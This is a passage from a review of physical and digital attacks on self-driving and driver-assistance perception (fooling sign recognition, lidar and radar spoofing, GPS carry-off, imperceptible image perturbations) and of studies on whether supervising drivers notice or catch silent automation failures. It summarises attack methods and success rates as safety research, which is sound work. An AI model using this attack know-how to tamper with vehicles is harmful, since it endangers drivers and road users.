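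An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work throughout the approach, while one that fakes a sign only has to work once. Suppose the approach has *m* stretches, each long enough for the car to register a sign, and the attack works in each independently with probability *p*. Hiding then succeeds with probability *p*ᵐ, and faking with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ. With five stretches and *p* = 0.5, hiding works about 3% of the time and faking about 97%.

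This calculation treats the stretches as independent, which they probably aren't, since a sticker that fools the camera at 20 metres is more likely than usual to fool it at 15. The real gap is likely to be smaller, but the calculation still lowers earlier results. Wang, Xie and colleagues scored three hiding attacks frame by frame on laboratory networks that the attacker knew in full, and found average success rates of 57%, 87% and 48%. With memory taken into account, the rates fell to about 7%, 45% and 5%. For one method that can either hide a stop sign or fake one, they estimated transfer success at 12% for hiding and 64% for faking.

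UC Irvine quotes the lead author as saying that memory makes it "much easier than we expected" to fake a stop sign. The calculation supports him, but the researchers only hid signs from the four production cars and did not make any of them obey a fake one. They also judged success by what appeared on the dashboard, without checking whether the car would have braked.

The dashboard also matters to the supervisor because it is the only place where a misread sign could show up. All three cars that read speed limits displayed a new limit only once they were halfway past the sign, which is sensible because the limit starts there. But in the roadworks example, the car had to begin braking 100 metres earlier, so a driver who checked the display for errors would see "100" too late. With a hidden stop sign, the driver has even less evidence, because the only clue is that an icon doesn't appear.

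### Changes too small to see

A small enough change to an image leaves a person unable to notice it, let alone misinterpret it. Recent work applies such changes to end-to-end systems, which Zhang and colleagues left out of their review. These systems have no separate step for reading lanes or signs, so the error affects the steering almost directly.

In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) attacked two such models in simulation. When not attacked, one model completed all ten test routes without leaving the road. When the researchers altered one camera frame in every ten, it completed 17% of the distance on average and had an off-road rate of 40%. Occasional changes were enough because each wrong movement changed the camera images the model received next, much as with the dirty road.

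The attacker needed to know the inner workings of the model's image-processing component. Pictures made to attack one model and then shown to the other succeeded 13% of the time in one direction and 47% in the other. In the 47% direction, cruder and more visible methods did about as well. Each altered picture also took almost seven seconds to compute, which is workable in a simulation but too slow for a camera in traffic.

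The title's claim that the attacks are imperceptible is based on scores computed by software, and the study includes no judgements by human observers. One score compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures and gives 1 if they are identical. The altered frames scored 0.956. Another uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures would look to a person. Such scores are reasonable for comparing methods, and on this evidence the new method is much subtler than most of its rivals. But they average over the whole picture, so a small conspicuous blotch barely changes the score, and they do not establish what a person would notice in two seconds or in two minutes.

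The scores hardly matter for a driver, who looks at the road through the windscreen. Zeng and colleagues changed the camera's pictures digitally, so the driver would not see even a garish alteration. Subtlety would matter more for a remote operator watching the camera feed or an investigator with the recordings. The researchers suggest that an attacker could also print the changes and fix them to billboards or traffic lights, where drivers could see them. However, the scores for digital frames provide little evidence of how a printed version would look, or whether it would still work after distance, weather and a camera lens had degraded the image.

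Other claims that people will not notice an attack also need testing with people. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes its altered signs as less perceptible to people because their design is specific to speed limit signs. This is a plausible reason to expect drivers to miss the changes, but it is weaker evidence than a test with drivers. Wang, Xie and colleagues did not test human observers, and their stickers are easy to see. Zhang and colleagues occasionally mention stealth but leave it out of their systematic analysis. The road-patch survey found that people can see an attack without suspecting it, so an attacker may not need to make it invisible.

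### Attacks too brief to catch

A projector can put a pattern on a road, a vehicle or a sign and then remove it. Zhang and colleagues include an attack that flashes the light in short bursts. Someone looking straight at the spot might see a flicker, but a driver checking a mirror would see nothing. A camera that takes a picture every 50 milliseconds would keep recording the scene while the driver looked away.

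Brief attacks often fail after the initial detection, because object-tracking software smooths out occasional bad frames. A phantom pedestrian that appears for a twentieth of a second may never make the car brake. Zhang and colleagues call an attack's ability to sustain an error "continuity" and consider it essential for many effects. For example, a false obstacle has to persist over several frames before the car will stop for it. In one study they cite, sustaining a false prediction over six frames was much harder than producing it in one. Some projections also work only in the dark.

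Sign memory removes much of this protection. If a car stores a sign for a minute after detecting it for a second, it could display or obey a fake sign long after the light has gone out, and a driver who looked for the sign would see only an empty verge. This is an inference, because Wang, Xie and colleagues tested the memory with real signs and a stationary car. Confirming it would require a test with a projector and a moving car.

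### Light, radio and sound that people cannot sense

Infrared light can alter a speed sign, and according to Zhang and colleagues, it can also create false objects, make a car misread a traffic signal or upset the car's estimate of its own position. But the light has to hit the camera or the right surface as the car moves, and aiming is a known weakness of infrared and laser attacks.

Lidar, a sensor on many driverless cars, sends out laser pulses and times their echoes to build a three-dimensional map of points. An attacker who sends well-timed pulses can add points where there is no object, or mask the echoes from a real one. Zhang and colleagues judge the most direct attack, a phantom obstacle just in front of the car, difficult with modern sensors at distances under 5 metres. They think a moving phantom further away is more practical. The tracking software follows it, the prediction software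 predicts that it will cross the car's path, and the planning software brakes hard. The person inside sees only an empty road, so their first cue is the seat belt tightening as the car brakes.

Radar works similarly but uses radio waves, and false signals can add objects or drown out real ones. Radar also supports automatic emergency braking and blind-spot detection in ordinary cars. A driver would have no reason to notice that such a feature had stopped detecting objects until it was needed. However, hiding a real object takes a strong signal, and the attacker's signal weakens with distance.

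Sound can disturb the small sensors that measure acceleration and rotation. At the right pitch, which is sometimes too high for people to hear, it makes the sensors' tiny moving parts vibrate as if the vehicle were moving. The software then corrects for a movement that never happened. This matters most for drones, which rely on the sensors to stay level. Sound can also disturb a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture. But the source has to be close and well aligned, and background noise or the sensor's mounting can spoil the effect.

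One attack in the review combines sound with a visible patch. The car detects objects normally when only the patch is present, but fails when the sound also plays. A suspicious owner could find the patch, drive past it several times without a problem, and reasonably conclude that it was harmless.

### False satellite positions

Satellite positioning depends on very small differences in time. Radio signals travel about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so an error of 12 billionths corresponds to 3.6 metres, the width of a highway lane. In a form of spoofing called a carry-off attack, imitation signals start out aligned with the real ones, gradually overpower them and then shift the receiver's calculated position away from its true one. A person watching the map sees no jump in position and no loss of signal.

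The error affects the steering if the car finds its lane by comparing its position with a detailed map. If the receiver places the car a metre to the right of its true position, the car steers left to correct this and ends up a metre left of the lane's centre, while its map shows it centred.

Many cars are less exposed than this suggests. OpenPilot, for example, uses a camera to keep a car in its lane, so a false position would be more likely to send the car down the wrong road than off the road. Self-driving cars that do use satellite positions combine them with data from motion sensors, lidar and cameras. This is called sensor fusion, and it limits the harm when the sources disagree. But Zhang and colleagues cite an attack that produced off-road errors in a fused system when it gave the satellite position more weight than the better sensors. They estimate that spoofing is usually precise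 to about a metre. An attacker could therefore push a car out of its lane, since 0.285 metres was enough on a local road, but could not choose exactly where the car ends up.

A false position can also corrupt data from other sensors. A car moves while its lidar scans, and some systems use satellite data to correct for that movement, so a false position distorts the shapes the lidar reports. The published version of this attack requires the attacker to know what the victim's lidar detects, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that a remote attacker would know this. Ships and aircraft have received false satellite positions outside the laboratory.

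### From the laboratory to the road

There is less evidence for all these attacks in more realistic settings. Researchers have often fooled networks in the laboratory, but Zhang and colleagues found that they had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors. An object that vanishes from the lidar data may still be clearly visible in the camera image. Attackers also rarely know which sensors and software the victim has, though many of the studies assume that they know everything.

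Fusion does not protect every function. Wang, Xie and colleagues checked the manuals and websites of 13 brands that offer sign recognition, and for 12 of them found no mention of any source other than the camera. If those cars do rely on the camera alone, a sticker that fools it is enough to defeat sign recognition. The clearest result on recent production cars is still modest, with one model missing one kind of sign at walking pace or slightly faster on a car park roof.

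An attack that works on only one car model can still affect many cars, and an attacker who can buy or rent that model can try stickers until one works. Researchers staged all the attacks described here, so their results do not show whether, or how often, anyone has used such an attack maliciously on a public road. Crash reports might not show this either, because a pattern projected onto a sign may leave no trace.

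## Do drivers know when the machine will misread a sign or road?

A driver approaching a stop sign defaced with stickers might notice the stickers, recognise them as a deliberate attack, or predict that the car will misread the sign. Only the prediction gives the driver a reason to take over before the car makes a mistake. A driver who believes that cars misread all dirty signs would take over in time without suspecting an attack, while one who notices the stickers but assumes the car can cope would do nothing.

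Drivers may well notice marks on a sign or road, but surveys suggest that few then expect the machine to fail. Security researchers sometimes write as though noticing were enough. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), for example, lists as a limitation of earlier sticker and light attacks that human drivers can often detect them.

### Judging the machine by one's own eyesight

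*Drivers’ Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems* (Garcia, Mishler and colleagues, 2022) recruited 281 people through a US university's research participation system and analysed answers from the 205 who passed two attention checks. Participants saw an ordinary stop sign and the same sign under a multicoloured, see-through film, made with a published method for fooling sign-reading networks. Without being told that one of the pictures was malicious, they rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each picture showed a stop sign, and that "current AI technology" would classify it as one.

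The film barely affected participants' ratings of their own ability, which went from 4.96 to 4.92, while their rating of the machine fell from 4.50 to 4.15. They evidently expected the film to affect a machine more than it affected them, but still thought the machine would probably read the signs correctly. The researchers considered this far too optimistic, because an earlier study had reported that networks classified such signs correctly 0% of the time.

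General knowledge of AI did not seem to help. People who said they understood AI better rated the machine slightly higher on the ordinary sign, but self-rated understanding had no significant link to ratings of the altered one. They also tended to trust AI more. People who trusted AI in automated driving rated it higher on the altered sign.

A study of one stop sign and one kind of attack is a narrow basis for a conclusion. In a larger study, *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs*, Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 11 types of sign, including speed limit, school zone and roundabout signs. They recruited 230 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. They excluded 34 who appeared to have used software to fill in the survey, 16 who failed attention checks and 14 who had no driving licence. The remaining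 166 saw two pictures of each type of sign, each in four versions, and rated all 88 images from 1 to 7, once for themselves and once for the machine.

| Version | What a person sees | What the researchers expected of a machine | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | An ordinary sign | Reads it correctly | 6.16 |
| Faint perturbation | A sign almost identical to the original | Misreads it | 6.16 |
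| Visible perturbation | A sign with obvious marks, still legible | Misreads it | 6.15 |
| Scrambled pixels | A picture that is hard to recognise | Struggles, as a person does | 2.54 |

These means combine the ratings for people and machines. Participants rated themselves slightly higher overall (5.33 against 5.18), but the gap did not differ significantly between versions. They gave the machine about 6 out of 7 even on the attacked signs, so there is no evidence they expected the attacks to harm the machine's performance more than their own.

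The researchers had predicted that people would be more confident in the machine when the perturbation was faint than when it was visible. They suggest that this did not happen because participants did not know that either kind could make a machine fail, so seeing the perturbation made no difference. The scrambled pictures support this explanation. Participants knew that the machine had limits, but they assumed those limits were the same as their own. Someone who judges the machine by what they can read themselves will be equally confident in it for a clean sign, a faintly altered one and a visibly altered one, because all three are easy for them to read.

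Participants also thought that both they and the machine would do better on signs they considered more important for safety. People may know those signs better, but the researchers point out that a network does not give a stop sign extra processing because it matters more.

The survey's length could also have contributed. Participants answered 176 almost identical questions over about 55 minutes on average. The statement always named the correct sign, so a tired person could agree whenever the picture looked roughly like a road sign. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge the risk of fatigue. They did not ask whether anyone had seen the perturbations, so participants may have noticed the visible marks and thought them harmless, or may have stopped looking closely.

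### Seeing the marks without suspecting an attack

In a survey for *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023) showed 100 car owners in the United States pictures of a stop sign with and without an adversarial pattern, and of a local road with and without the dirty patch designed by Sato and colleagues. Participants did not know that any of the pictures showed an attack. They rated how well a person and a machine would recognise the sign or the lane lines, and how safely each would drive there.

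This time, participants rated both people and machines much lower on the altered pictures, which the researchers take as evidence that participants could tell them from normal ones. The machine's average rating on the altered pictures was still above 4, the midpoint of the seven-point scale. Participants doubted the machine more on the altered stop sign than on the dirty road, where they thought it would find the lane lines about as well as a person. In slides presenting the study, the researchers suggest that people may have heard of attacks on stop signs, which had been studied for some time. If so, participants did not apply what they knew about those attacks to the road surface.

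Each participant was then asked to imagine supervising the car and shown one of two simulated drives, each about 11 seconds long. Forty-three of them saw the car drive onto the dirty patch, swerve left and hit an oncoming truck. Of these, 28 blamed a malfunction, error or confusion in the machine, and 24 mentioned the condition of the road. Several took the patch for ice. Most therefore recognized that the machine had failed, although the crash made this fairly obvious. On average, they did not believe that an attack had caused the crash.

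The other 57 watched a car overshoot the altered stop sign without hitting anything. Of these, 54 wrote that it had stopped at the sign, and 13 wrote that it had not stopped or that a person had intervened. The counts overlap because the researchers could count one answer under several headings. Only three mentioned anything wrong with the sign. Zhang, Chen and Xiong suggest that the error may have looked normal because human drivers often overshoot stop signs too.

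The stop-sign film is weak evidence about whether people recognise attacks, because most viewers had not noticed a failure that needed explaining. But it suggests that people can miss the consequence of a misread sign even when told to supervise the car.

Drivers also had good reason not to suspect an attack, since dirt and ice are common and adversarial road patches are known mainly from research. *Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks* (Aliebrahimi, 2022) describes an earlier simulator study in which ten drivers also thought a cyberattack on their own vehicle was unlikely. Mistaking an attack for ordinary dirt does no harm if the driver still expects the car to have trouble with dirt.

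The researchers also asked what the car should have told the driver. After the dirty-road film, 34 of the 43 viewers wanted an alert, 20 wanted the reasons for the car's decisions and 18 wanted an explanation of its errors. Only 11 wanted the car to ask the driver to take over. Viewers of the stop-sign film most often wanted the car to mention the stop sign explicitly (20 of 57) or to give an alert (19). Eleven wanted the reasons for its decisions and eight an explanation of its errors, while 25 seemed unsure why anyone would need to take over. The car could meet most of these requests only if it could detect that it was in difficulty.

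Sato and colleagues' takeover survey asked people whether they would act, which is closer to a supervisor's decision than asking whether the machine will cope. A driver might think the machine 90% likely to cope and still take over, because braking has little downside. Yet most participants would have left the car in control even with the most conspicuous patch just ahead. Inexperience is unlikely to be the main reason, since 79% had used at least one lane-centring system and all had watched demonstration videos.

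Sato and colleagues expect fewer people to take over in practice, partly because their digitally added patches may have looked unnatural. They also told participants that the survey was about road surface patterns such as patches and scratches, which probably made people look harder at the road than on an ordinary drive.

### Why the two groups' results differ

Both research groups found that people rate the machine highly on altered signs and roads. The alteration made no measurable difference to those ratings in Garcia and colleagues' 2025 study and lowered them slightly in their 2022 study, but it lowered them a lot in Zhang, Chen and Xiong's survey.

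The number of pictures may explain much of this. Participants in the 2022 study saw only two pictures, and those in Zhang, Chen and Xiong's survey saw four. Both studies showed a normal and an altered version of the same scene close together, which makes the difference easier to notice. The 2025 study mixed 88 pictures in random order. This is closer to driving, where people see an altered sign without a clean copy for comparison, although drivers don't spend nearly an hour rating signs.

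The groups also used different methods to create the perturbations, so the marks may have been easier to see in one study than in another. Zhang, Chen and Xiong asked whether the road picture showed the lane lines "clearly", and a patch of dirt could lower that rating without anyone suspecting that the dirt was dangerous. Their two road pictures differed in other ways too, such as the size of the truck, although they expected this to have little effect.

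The participants also differed. The 2022 study used mostly young people at one university, the 2025 study used Mechanical Turk workers, and the third study used car owners from another survey site. The side-by-side comparison seems to me the most likely cause of the larger drop, but only an experiment that varied these features one at a time could establish the cause.

### A failure rate that nobody measured

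To show that people overestimate the machine, researchers need to know how often it fails. Both groups took their failure rates from earlier research on attacks, and neither tested its pictures on a current car. The 0% accuracy in Garcia and colleagues' 2022 study comes from a 2017 paper on fooling neural networks, but their participants rated an unspecified "current AI technology".

Those participants' optimism may have been justified if they had a new car in mind, because the sticker attacks that Wang, Xie and colleagues tried on recent models almost always failed. UC Irvine's announcement of that study emphasised how cheap and easy such attacks are, so someone who read only the announcement might well have trusted the cars too little. The ratings measure agreement with a statement, so an average of 4.15 out of 5 does not mean that people expect the machine to succeed 83% of the time.

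The surveys therefore do not establish how much people overestimate machine vision. They are better evidence that people cannot pick out the signs it is most likely to misread. A supervising driver needs to do this, because the car reads most signs correctly and the driver must identify the few it will not. A driver whose trust matches the car's average performance, but who trusts it equally on every legible sign, will be unprepared whenever an attack succeeds.

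### Noticing an attacked sign while driving

Garcia and colleagues (2025) said they knew of no quantitative study of whether people can detect such manipulations in realistic driving. Two simulator studies address nearly the same question.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Avara*, put 89 people in a virtual car, using a headset that tracked their eyes. The car stopped by itself at a clean stop sign and then at a dirty one, but ignored a third sign, which carried one of several adversarial patterns. Participants could take over at any time with a handheld controller, and 37 of them (42%) did so at the attacked sign. A separate analysis in the paper gives takeover rates of 69% for attacked signs and 16% for dirty ones. The 69% may differ from the 42% because the researchers removed outliers and rescaled some of the data. Participants also looked at the attacked signs for longer at a time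 than the dirty ones and rated them as more abnormal (3.60 against 2.28 out of 5).

This is more encouraging than the surveys, since many drivers treated the attacked sign differently from a dirty one. But the researchers had made the attacked sign easier to see. In a pilot study, the car travelled at 45 mph in dim light, and many participants had trouble making out the pattern. They often began to brake when they saw a red shape in the distance and paid the sign little attention as they got closer. For the main study, the researchers brightened the scene, reduced the speed to 30 mph, and left out other cars and pedestrians.

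A takeover also does not show what the driver was thinking. One participant took over at every junction because they could never fully trust an automated car. Another saw a "big black hole" on the sign and guessed that it might be broken. The simulated car braked so hard (10 metres per second squared) that it needed only about 9 metres to stop from 30 mph. Anyone who took over further back than that was relying on the sign's appearance or general caution, because the car had not yet done anything wrong.

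The patterns that looked oddest did not prompt the most takeovers. Drivers looked longest at a pattern designed for projection onto the sign and at one other design, and rated these two the most abnormal, but only 52% and 58% took over. When the sign had an adversarial shadow, 81% took over. One driver said they had slowed down to get a better look at the shadowed sign. With 89 participants spread over eight patterns, these percentages are rough, but they fit the survey finding that people can see something odd without expecting the car to fail.

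Security researchers use structural similarity scores to estimate how visible an attack is, as Zeng and colleagues did for their "imperceptible" attacks. In the drives, a score of this kind had a correlation of only 0.13 with whether drivers took over.

In the first drive, the car went straight through a stop sign at the third junction. Afterwards, 57 participants correctly reported that the car had behaved abnormally there, 24 named the wrong junction, and ten had noticed nothing. More than a third had missed the failure or placed it at the wrong junction, even though the simulation had no other traffic to distract them. These figures include two people who later dropped out.

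In the other study, Aliebrahimi tested 20 drivers in a Level 2 simulator. Each driver completed four drives, and each drive had a different attack, such as a manipulated stop sign, a bright light or interference with the instrument panel. Most participants noticed the attacks, but only about half took over, and in one of the four attacks nobody did. They were more likely to act when they knew what could go wrong, such as the car failing to stop at a stop sign. The sample is small, but again noticing a problem and acting on it did not always go together.

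### Does teaching drivers about attacks help?

Ma and colleagues also tested a short lesson. After the first drive, they showed participants examples of adversarial stop signs, different from those in the experiment, and explained how such attacks work and what they can do to an automated car. Participants then repeated the drive. The number who took over at the attacked sign rose from 37 of 89 (42%) to 57 (64%), and the number who correctly reported where the car had misbehaved rose from 57 to 75.

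These are large improvements, but the lesson may not have caused all of them. The attacked sign was again the third one, and many participants had just watched the car fail to stop for it. Ma and colleagues describe no comparison group that repeated the drive without the lesson. In their pilot study, when the attacked sign came second, the car's failure to stop surprised many drivers and made them more cautious at the next junction, even without a lesson.

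Even after the lesson, 32 people did not take over. Most of them had encountered one of the subtler patterns. One saw a shadow on the sign but thought it looked normal, and it did resemble the shadows that trees and poles often cast on signs.

Specific knowledge may be more useful than general familiarity with AI. Aliebrahimi found that drivers who knew more cybersecurity terms had higher situation awareness, whereas Garcia and colleagues' 2022 study found mainly that people who felt they understood AI trusted it more. Neither result proves that knowledge caused the difference. For example, drivers who know about cybersecurity may also be more cautious or more used to simulators.

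In Zhang, Chen and Xiong's survey, participants who had watched the crash became warier of AI in driving in general, but this does not help them tell which signs the car might misread. The car could instead explain its difficulties during the drive. *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, by Li, Gao and colleagues, reports preliminary simulator results suggesting that the benefit varies with the type of attack.

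Teaching drivers to distrust marked signs and roads would also lead to many unnecessary takeovers, because nearly all such marks are harmless. Ma and colleagues report takeovers after the lesson only for the attacked sign, so it is unclear whether drivers also became more suspicious of ordinary signs. After a false alarm at a stop sign, the driver has only pressed the brake once. Patches and stains on the road are much more common, and a driver who took over for every one would get little use out of lane centring.

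## How do drivers respond when automation fails without warning?

Drivers who know that the automation will fail at some point usually regain control about two seconds after it does, even without a warning. Drivers with no reason to expect a failure respond later, and some never respond, even while looking straight at the object they are about to hit. Ma and colleagues gave people a lesson on adversarial signs that made them more like the drivers who expect a failure, but few drivers on the road have had such a lesson.

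### When the steering stops

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) split the driver's task in a silent failure into detecting that the vehicle has failed and then responding safely. Few experiments have measured how people steer when nothing alerts them. In one of the more detailed ones, 30 people drove a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h) along a road of straights and gentle bends. The automation steered and controlled the speed while they kept their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals. It switched itself off six times in each of two 12-minute drives. The steering wheel turned by 0.2 degrees, a movement the researchers had tested beforehand to make sure it was hard to notice. A symbol on the dashboard also changed, but it could warn only drivers who were looking at it.

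On one drive, participants had to read messages on electronic road signs. On the other, they also played a touchscreen game in which they looked for upward-pointing arrows in a grid and tried to beat a score.

Drivers regained control after all 360 failures. They took 1.49 seconds on average when they had only the signs to read, and 2.18 seconds when they had the arrows as well. (The paper swaps these averages in its text, but the rest of it makes the correct order clear.) They were slower on straights (2.41 seconds) than on bends (1.52 seconds). A car that stops steering on a bend soon visibly points the wrong way, while on a straight it seems on course for longer.

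In 50 of the 356 cases with usable data, or about one in seven, the driver took over too late to stop the centre of the car from crossing into the next lane. Thirty-five of these crossings happened on the drive with the arrows. Drivers reacted faster on bends, but 32 of the 50 crossings happened there, probably because the car needed a larger correction.

Drivers would also probably respond more slowly on real roads, as the researchers themselves expected. Written instructions had told the drivers in the simulator that the automation would fail, and it did so every one to three minutes. They took 2.21 seconds to respond to the first failure in a set, 1.71 to the second and 1.57 to the third, so they were evidently learning to anticipate failures. By one estimate, a capable partly automated car needs its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, or every two to three and a half hours at 70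 mph. Failures in the simulator were about 60 to 100 times as frequent.

Mole and colleagues varied the severity of the steering failure and gave some drivers a mental task to do at the same time. Both affected how quickly drivers responded and how much their response times varied. A milder failure gives the driver more time, but the driver also takes longer to respond to it. The model they built from these results predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

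### When the car does not brake

A failure to brake gives the driver even less to feel, because the car carries on as before. In *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2020) used a simulator to test drivers with adaptive cruise control, which normally slows the car to keep its distance from the one ahead, but here silently failed to respond when the lead car braked. For comparison, people also drove with ordinary cruise control, which holds a set speed and never brakes for traffic. Drivers braked later with the adaptive system. With both systems, they braked sooner when the situation was more urgent.

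The researchers compared two models to explain the delay, both based on looming, the growth of an object's image as the driver gets closer. If the car ahead is *d* away and the gap is closing at speed *v*, the car's image grows at a relative rate of about *v*/*d*. At 40 metres and 10 metres per second, it grows by 25% per second. The inverse, *d*/*v*, is the time to collision if the closing speed stays constant, in this case four seconds.

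With ordinary cruise control, drivers can respond directly to looming, the growth in the apparent size of the car ahead as they get closer to it. According to the first model, drivers with the adaptive system expect it to brake and slow this growth, so they respond only to the difference between the looming they expect and the looming they see, which is very small at first. In the second model, supervising the system lowers the driver's arousal, so the same looming produces a weaker response.

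Both models fitted the braking times with the adaptive system well, though the first did so without new parameters. The choice between them matters in practice because a chime can help a drowsy driver but not one who is wide awake and waiting for the car to brake.

A separate simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, gives some support to the idea that drivers stay alert but wait to act. Most drivers acted ahead of the hazard when driving manually. With automation, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later and came closer to a collision. Automation had little effect on how soon they first looked at the hazard, and the researchers thought the one significant difference in looking times was probably due to chance.

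### Crashing with eyes on the hazard

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers used automation that was highly reliable but still needed supervision. After each driver had followed a lead car for 30 minutes, the lead car suddenly left the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the driver had to intervene.

The researchers had given drivers explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities, and had reminded them to supervise. The reminders appeared to work, since drivers kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the bag or the car. With a sample this size, the true rate could plausibly be between about 19% and 39%.

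These drivers could see the hazard but not whether the car would respond to it, and half an hour of smooth driving had given them good reason to assume that it would. In terms of situation awareness, they perceived the object but wrongly predicted what would happen next. The researchers conclude that engagement depends on understanding the need to act, so neither gaze nor hands on the wheel can establish that a driver is engaged.

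Some drivers in the test might reasonably have chosen to drive over a rubbish bag, and being on a test track may have made them feel that the organisers wouldn't let anything bad happen. But the drivers also received more instruction and reminders than the owner of an ordinary Level 2 car is likely to get.

Drivers' trust in the automation may explain which of them crashed. A chart in *How do we know the driver is in the loop* (Ljung Aust, 2020), a presentation by a Volvo researcher, compares the trust ratings of the 21 drivers who crashed with those of the 55 who did not. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021) found that drivers who highly trusted the automation tended to respond later, and that all the drivers who crashed were in this group. Drivers may have adjusted their ratings after a crash or near miss, so trust is a likely but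 unproven cause.

Pipkorn and colleagues also found that requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to how they responded. But *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) reports that students in a desktop simulator were more likely to respond if they had a hand on the wheel. The 26 students supervised automation while doing a memory task on a laptop, half of them with a hand on the wheel and half without. The automation drove at 70 km/h straight towards a fallen tree and later a stalled motorcycle, leaving the students about five seconds to respond to the tree and two to the motorcycle.

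The two results may be compatible. The students had a second screen to look at, and keeping a hand on the wheel may have kept them more involved in the driving. The drivers on the test track were already watching the road, so holding the wheel would have helped them less.

Cabrall and colleagues also found that students supervising the automation looked away more and failed to respond to more hazards than students driving an ordinary simulated car. The whole drive lasted under three minutes, with the first hazard after about one minute, so hours of boredom cannot explain this. However, the researchers did not tell the students whether to prioritize the driving or the laptop task, which made distraction rather likely.

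### Are takeover requests any faster?

In the figures that Liang and colleagues cite, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over after a request, longer than the 1.5 to 2.2 seconds in the silent steering failures. The experiments differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't show that warnings slow people down. Many of the drivers in takeover experiments had been reading or watching videos, as they may at Level 3, while drivers in the silent-failure experiments knew about the failures, which came every couple of minutes. Traffic also differed. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

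Drivers respond faster in real cars than in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose individual averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Many of those drivers were probably trained testers, who expect trouble.

Average takeover times also obscure the slowest responses. The distribution is right-skewed, with a minority of drivers taking far longer than the rest. Young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79, so a time of 5.5 seconds was not especially unusual. Averages can obscure even more when failures are silent, because drivers who never take over have no response time to include, and a study could report a fast average that leaves out everyone who crashed.

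With a takeover request, the driver also knows when to start responding. In a silent failure, the response time includes the time to discover the problem as well as the time to act on it, and only the second part resembles an ordinary takeover. Discovery might take half a second if the steering wheel lurches, or last until impact if the driver expects the automation to handle a stationary car.

The type of hazard affects both parts. In *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), a simulator study of partly automated driving, participants encountered either a moving pedestrian or a crash scene while doing no other task, holding a conversation or doing a memory exercise. The type of hazard influenced their takeovers more than the task did. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres, while crash scenes produced faster, steadier responses. The small effect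 of the tasks is consistent with the arrow game results, because these tasks mainly occupied the mind, whereas the arrows drew people's eyes away from the road.

Takeovers in everyday driving differ from those in the laboratory. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. They reviewed the recordings and kept 6,206 in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car, excluding planned turns, lane changes and stops at lights. When drivers braked or steered in these takeovers, they began before the system disengaged 65.6% of the time, so in most of these cases they acted on their own judgement.

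The danger of a collision often increased after the system disengaged. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the one ahead at disengagement. In 78.5% of those, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds afterward than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement, since braking takes time to build up. Experiments that stop measuring at the driver's first movement don't capture this increase in danger.

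Wang and Zhou also modelled how the same drivers braked by hand and applied the model to the moments before the takeover. Takeovers were more likely when the gap was closing faster, relative to its size, than the model predicted. This fits the looming explanation and suggests that drivers step in once the car's approach differs too much from how they would have approached.

The collection contains thousands of examples of alert supervision working, but it cannot be used to estimate how often supervision fails, because every clip contains a takeover. A driver who never noticed a problem would appear only if the automation later disengaged. The recordings came from people running OpenPilot-based equipment, although factory systems controlled the car in about two-thirds of the clips. People who install such equipment are probably more interested in automation than most.

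### How much time a drifting car leaves

Whether a driver can catch a steering failure depends on how fast the car drifts. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. If it drifts sideways at 0.3 metres per second, its wheels reach the line in three seconds. At 1 metre per second, they reach it in 0.9 seconds, about the average time Sato and colleagues' simulated road patch took to push a car out of its lane.

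The table shows how far the car would drift before the driver began to respond, using average times from the experiments.

| Situation | Average response | Drift at 0.3 m/s | Drift at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent failure, reading road signs | 1.49 s | 0.45 m, inside the line | 1.49 m, over by 0.59 m |
| Silent failure, reading signs and playing the arrow game | 2.18 s | 0.65 m, inside the line | 2.18 m, over by 1.28 m |
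| Takeover request, average across studies | 2.72 s | 0.82 m, just inside | 2.72 m, over by 1.82 m |
| Takeover request, young drivers who had been reading | 3.61 s | 1.08 m, over by 0.18 m | 3.61 m, over by 2.71 m |

When the car drifts at the slower rate, an average driver stays in the lane if they expect trouble but not if they have been reading. At the faster rate, the average driver doesn't come close to staying in the lane in either case.

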